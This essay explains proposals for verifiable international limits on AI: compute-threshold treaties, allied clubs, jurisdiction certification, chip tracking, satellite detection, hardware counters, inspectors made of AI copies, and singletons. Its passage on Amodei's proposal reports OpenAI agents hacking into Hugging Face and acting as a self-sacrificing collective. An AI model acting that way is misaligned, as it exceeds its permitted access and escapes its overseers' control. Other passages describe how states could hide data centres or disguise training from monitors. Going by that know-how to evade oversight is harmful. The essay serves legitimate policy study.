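A treaty between the United States and China alone would cover about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, based on figures in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Shulman's paper, has drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years if only those two countries paused. The draft therefore aims to include every country, with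 a council of the United States and China in charge at first.

The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new models trained on that scale. The treaty would also ban keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip manages 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years.

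Better algorithms could make these limits useless, so the treaty would also restrict some AI research. Governments would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They could punish violators with sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt another country's project as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and could help authoritarian governments, though they expect that last danger to be smaller than on the present course. They also acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist.

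Even this treaty would not ban superorganisms, because it restricts training but lets people run existing models in monitored facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares it with other proposals, two of which also limit how many calculations an owner's chips can do per second, which would limit how many copies could run at once. The proposed limits on training vary widely. The highest, 10²⁷ calculations, is a thousand times the one Scher and colleagues chose.

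### A club of allies or a certificate for each country

Governments can form a club without a rival's agreement, trading AI technology among members and withholding it from outsiders. In June 2026 Amodei proposed an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies. The Decoder compared this approach to the Cold War.

Such a club would have a lot of leverage over chips, because ASML's most advanced machines have no competitor and, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips. A member would keep the club's rules if expulsion would cost it more in lost trade than it would gain by dropping them. But a rival with no prospect of joining has nothing to gain by adopting the rules and a strong reason to build its own supply chain. The club would slow that rival, but members would still have to race against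 it.

The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, objects that if advanced AI endangers everyone, its governance can't be limited to one coalition. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, and it wants a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. It would check whether a country's regulators enforced international standards, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Certified countries would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made with the help of AI, and could also stop selling those countries chips. China could qualify for certification, though it could not join an alliance of democracies.

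Certification needs fewer international inspectors because national regulators do the daily work. However, the proposal covers only civilian AI, and a government could regulate its companies properly while running its own secret project. A country with its own chips and a fast-growing home market might also decide it could do without the trade.

For rivals who fear each other's armies, only a treaty with direct inspections addresses what worries them most. It also requires the most verification.

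### What inspectors can check now

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into watching chips that inspectors already know about, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They think governments could already watch known chips well enough, because inspectors can cut the power to a whole facility if they can't tell what it is doing. They also consider tracking new chips feasible, because so few factories can make them. They assess only the technology, not whether a government would accept the inspectors or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

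Hidden chips are the weak point in checking agreements between rival states. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave about a million with unknown owners.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually has big cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

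A government might manage to hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would pass a limit of 10²⁴ calculations in just over two days, long before a six-month search found them. They would need more than six years to pass a limit of 10²⁷. A higher limit is much easier to enforce, but it allows everyone to train more capable models legally. Gaining a decisive lead would probably take much more computing power than breaking either limit.

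*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections of data centres, including walkthroughs in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. The paper suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement would need, which governments could start doing without negotiating a treaty.

### What needs new hardware

Counting a country's chips shows what it could do with them, but a treaty also has to cover what it does with them. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check this. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help soon. The other methods rely on security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified,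 but they expect that states could evade the technical methods until much more research is done.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and found that the ones treaties need most are the least developed. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. H100 chips count their own calculations, but the counters are meant for debugging and don't resist tampering. According to an estimate Ansari cites, tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

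| Method | When it could be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Now | Loyal staff may stay silent |
| Video or on-site inspection | Now | Covers only known sites |
| Satellite images | Now, for sites above about 10,000 H100s | Misses small or disguised sites |
| Cloud companies' records | Now, if the companies cooperate | Omits computers that owners run themselves |
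| Devices attached to chips | After more research | Few have faced a determined opponent |
| Secure counters inside chips | After 5½ to 8 years | Older chips lack them |

Any agreement in the next few years would therefore depend mainly on people and inspections. Fist and colleagues recommend developing the technology now, even though they aren't sure slowing AI down would be worthwhile. This makes sense because governments can't build it quickly once they need it.

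To enforce a ban on superorganisms, inspectors would also have to learn the copies' motives, which none of the technical methods can measure.

### Inspectors made of copies

Shulman proposes inspectors who could find out much more. He imagines two states that distrust each other, each with a government staffed by copies from its own superorganism. They sign a treaty restricting a dangerous technology and enforce it with joint teams that include copies from both sides.

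The AI inspectors run inside a program whose code anyone can read and which protects them from tampering. They all see the same sensor feeds, and each has its own way to warn the world of a violation. Their messages are public and too short to hide codes. The countries regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved version so that they forget what they have seen, which lets a country admit them without fearing that they will reveal its military secrets. With enough copies, they could observe and test everyone in the world.

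This would solve the shortage of human inspectors and reduce the need to worry about leaks from them. But if the host country can alter the computers that run the AI inspectors, it can alter what the inspectors see, so the proposal still needs the tamper-resistant hardware that Baker and colleagues consider unfinished. Copies of one mind also share its blind spots, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. Such teams could not enforce a complete ban on superorganisms, since they would belong to superorganisms themselves.

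Something similar might work with an AI model instead of an emulation. Two states could agree on a model, let it read a company's secret records, have it report only whether the company had broken a rule, and then delete the model. Each state would first have to make sure the other had not tampered with it.

Shulman warns that a force able to enforce any treaty could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Unlike human officers, the force's members would not age or change sides. Baker and colleagues want to reduce a milder form of this danger by limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

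### Why a singleton would end the race

A singleton, meaning a single authority over all states, would end the race because no rival could gain power by dropping a burdensome ban. States would not need to catch each other cheating before it was too late, since the authority could stop it anywhere.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a race similar to Shulman's, in which countries that protect digital workers from mistreatment lose out to countries that don't. They mention two ways to stabilise the world if coordination failures threaten a catastrophe, which are to put the dangerous technology under central control or to monitor it closely enough to intercept any attempt to use it destructively.

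Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create, because stable copies could enforce agreements. This would lower the risk that competition continues until it has destroyed everything people value. He worries that competitors might eventually spread through space and use almost all the resources they found there to spread faster. He adds that a singleton might have to form before that happens, because nobody could control rivals scattered among the stars. But making a singleton easier to create would also raise the risk of one with bad values that nobody outside it could correct.

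Whether rivalry or a singleton is the greater risk depends on how dangerous the rivalry is and how long it lasts. If rivalry carries a 1 per cent chance of irreversible catastrophe each year, the chance over a century is about 63 per cent. A singleton with a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would then be the smaller risk, provided that it prevented the other catastrophes. If the yearly chance is only 0.1 per cent, the chance over a century is about 10 per cent, and the singleton is the greater risk. Nobody knows the yearly chance of catastrophe or the chance of tyranny, which favours a treaty that covers one technology and that its members can leave.

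### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed to slow AI progress in three steps:

- AI companies give independent evaluators permanent access much like that of employees.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

One of his reasons was that OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face. He describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. This description closely matches Shulman's definition of a superorganism, although OpenAI had not set out to build one.

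Under the plan, evaluators would provide the verification. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with them. They could notice a broken promise quickly because they would see models that a company uses only internally. But they would check only companies, so they would not see a secret government project. China's government would also have to trust evaluators whom American companies had let in.

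Kumari reports that, for the global step, Amodei lists agreements of increasing difficulty. They begin with bans on certain dangerous uses and tests for acute risks, then move to a global standards body and possibly a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He considers a broad limit on AI progress much harder because the incentive to cheat could be enormous. He also opposes a complete pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

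President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown within hours. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). He later wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China, and said the government already had enough power over AI companies, according to Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*. Two weeks later he signed the accord in which six companies promised outside audits, so he seems to have objected to slowing down but not to every kind of check.

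Other governments were not much more receptive. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy and that European governments ruled out halting AI. According to Mint, Beijing warned that "confrontation and vicious competition" would make AI hard to govern. American voters may be more sympathetic. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

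### What governments have agreed

The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections to check compliance. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could speed up a response by giving each side someone to call, but each government decides what to report.

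Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks.

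The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security goes a little further. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States or China. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. Outside testing is a form of verification, but a signatory can decide that it isn't appropriate. The Next Web reports that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk.

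On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His appeal includes verification in principle, but governments would still have to decide who the overseers are and what they may inspect. The United States and China have not announced anything that would let either country inspect the other's data centres.
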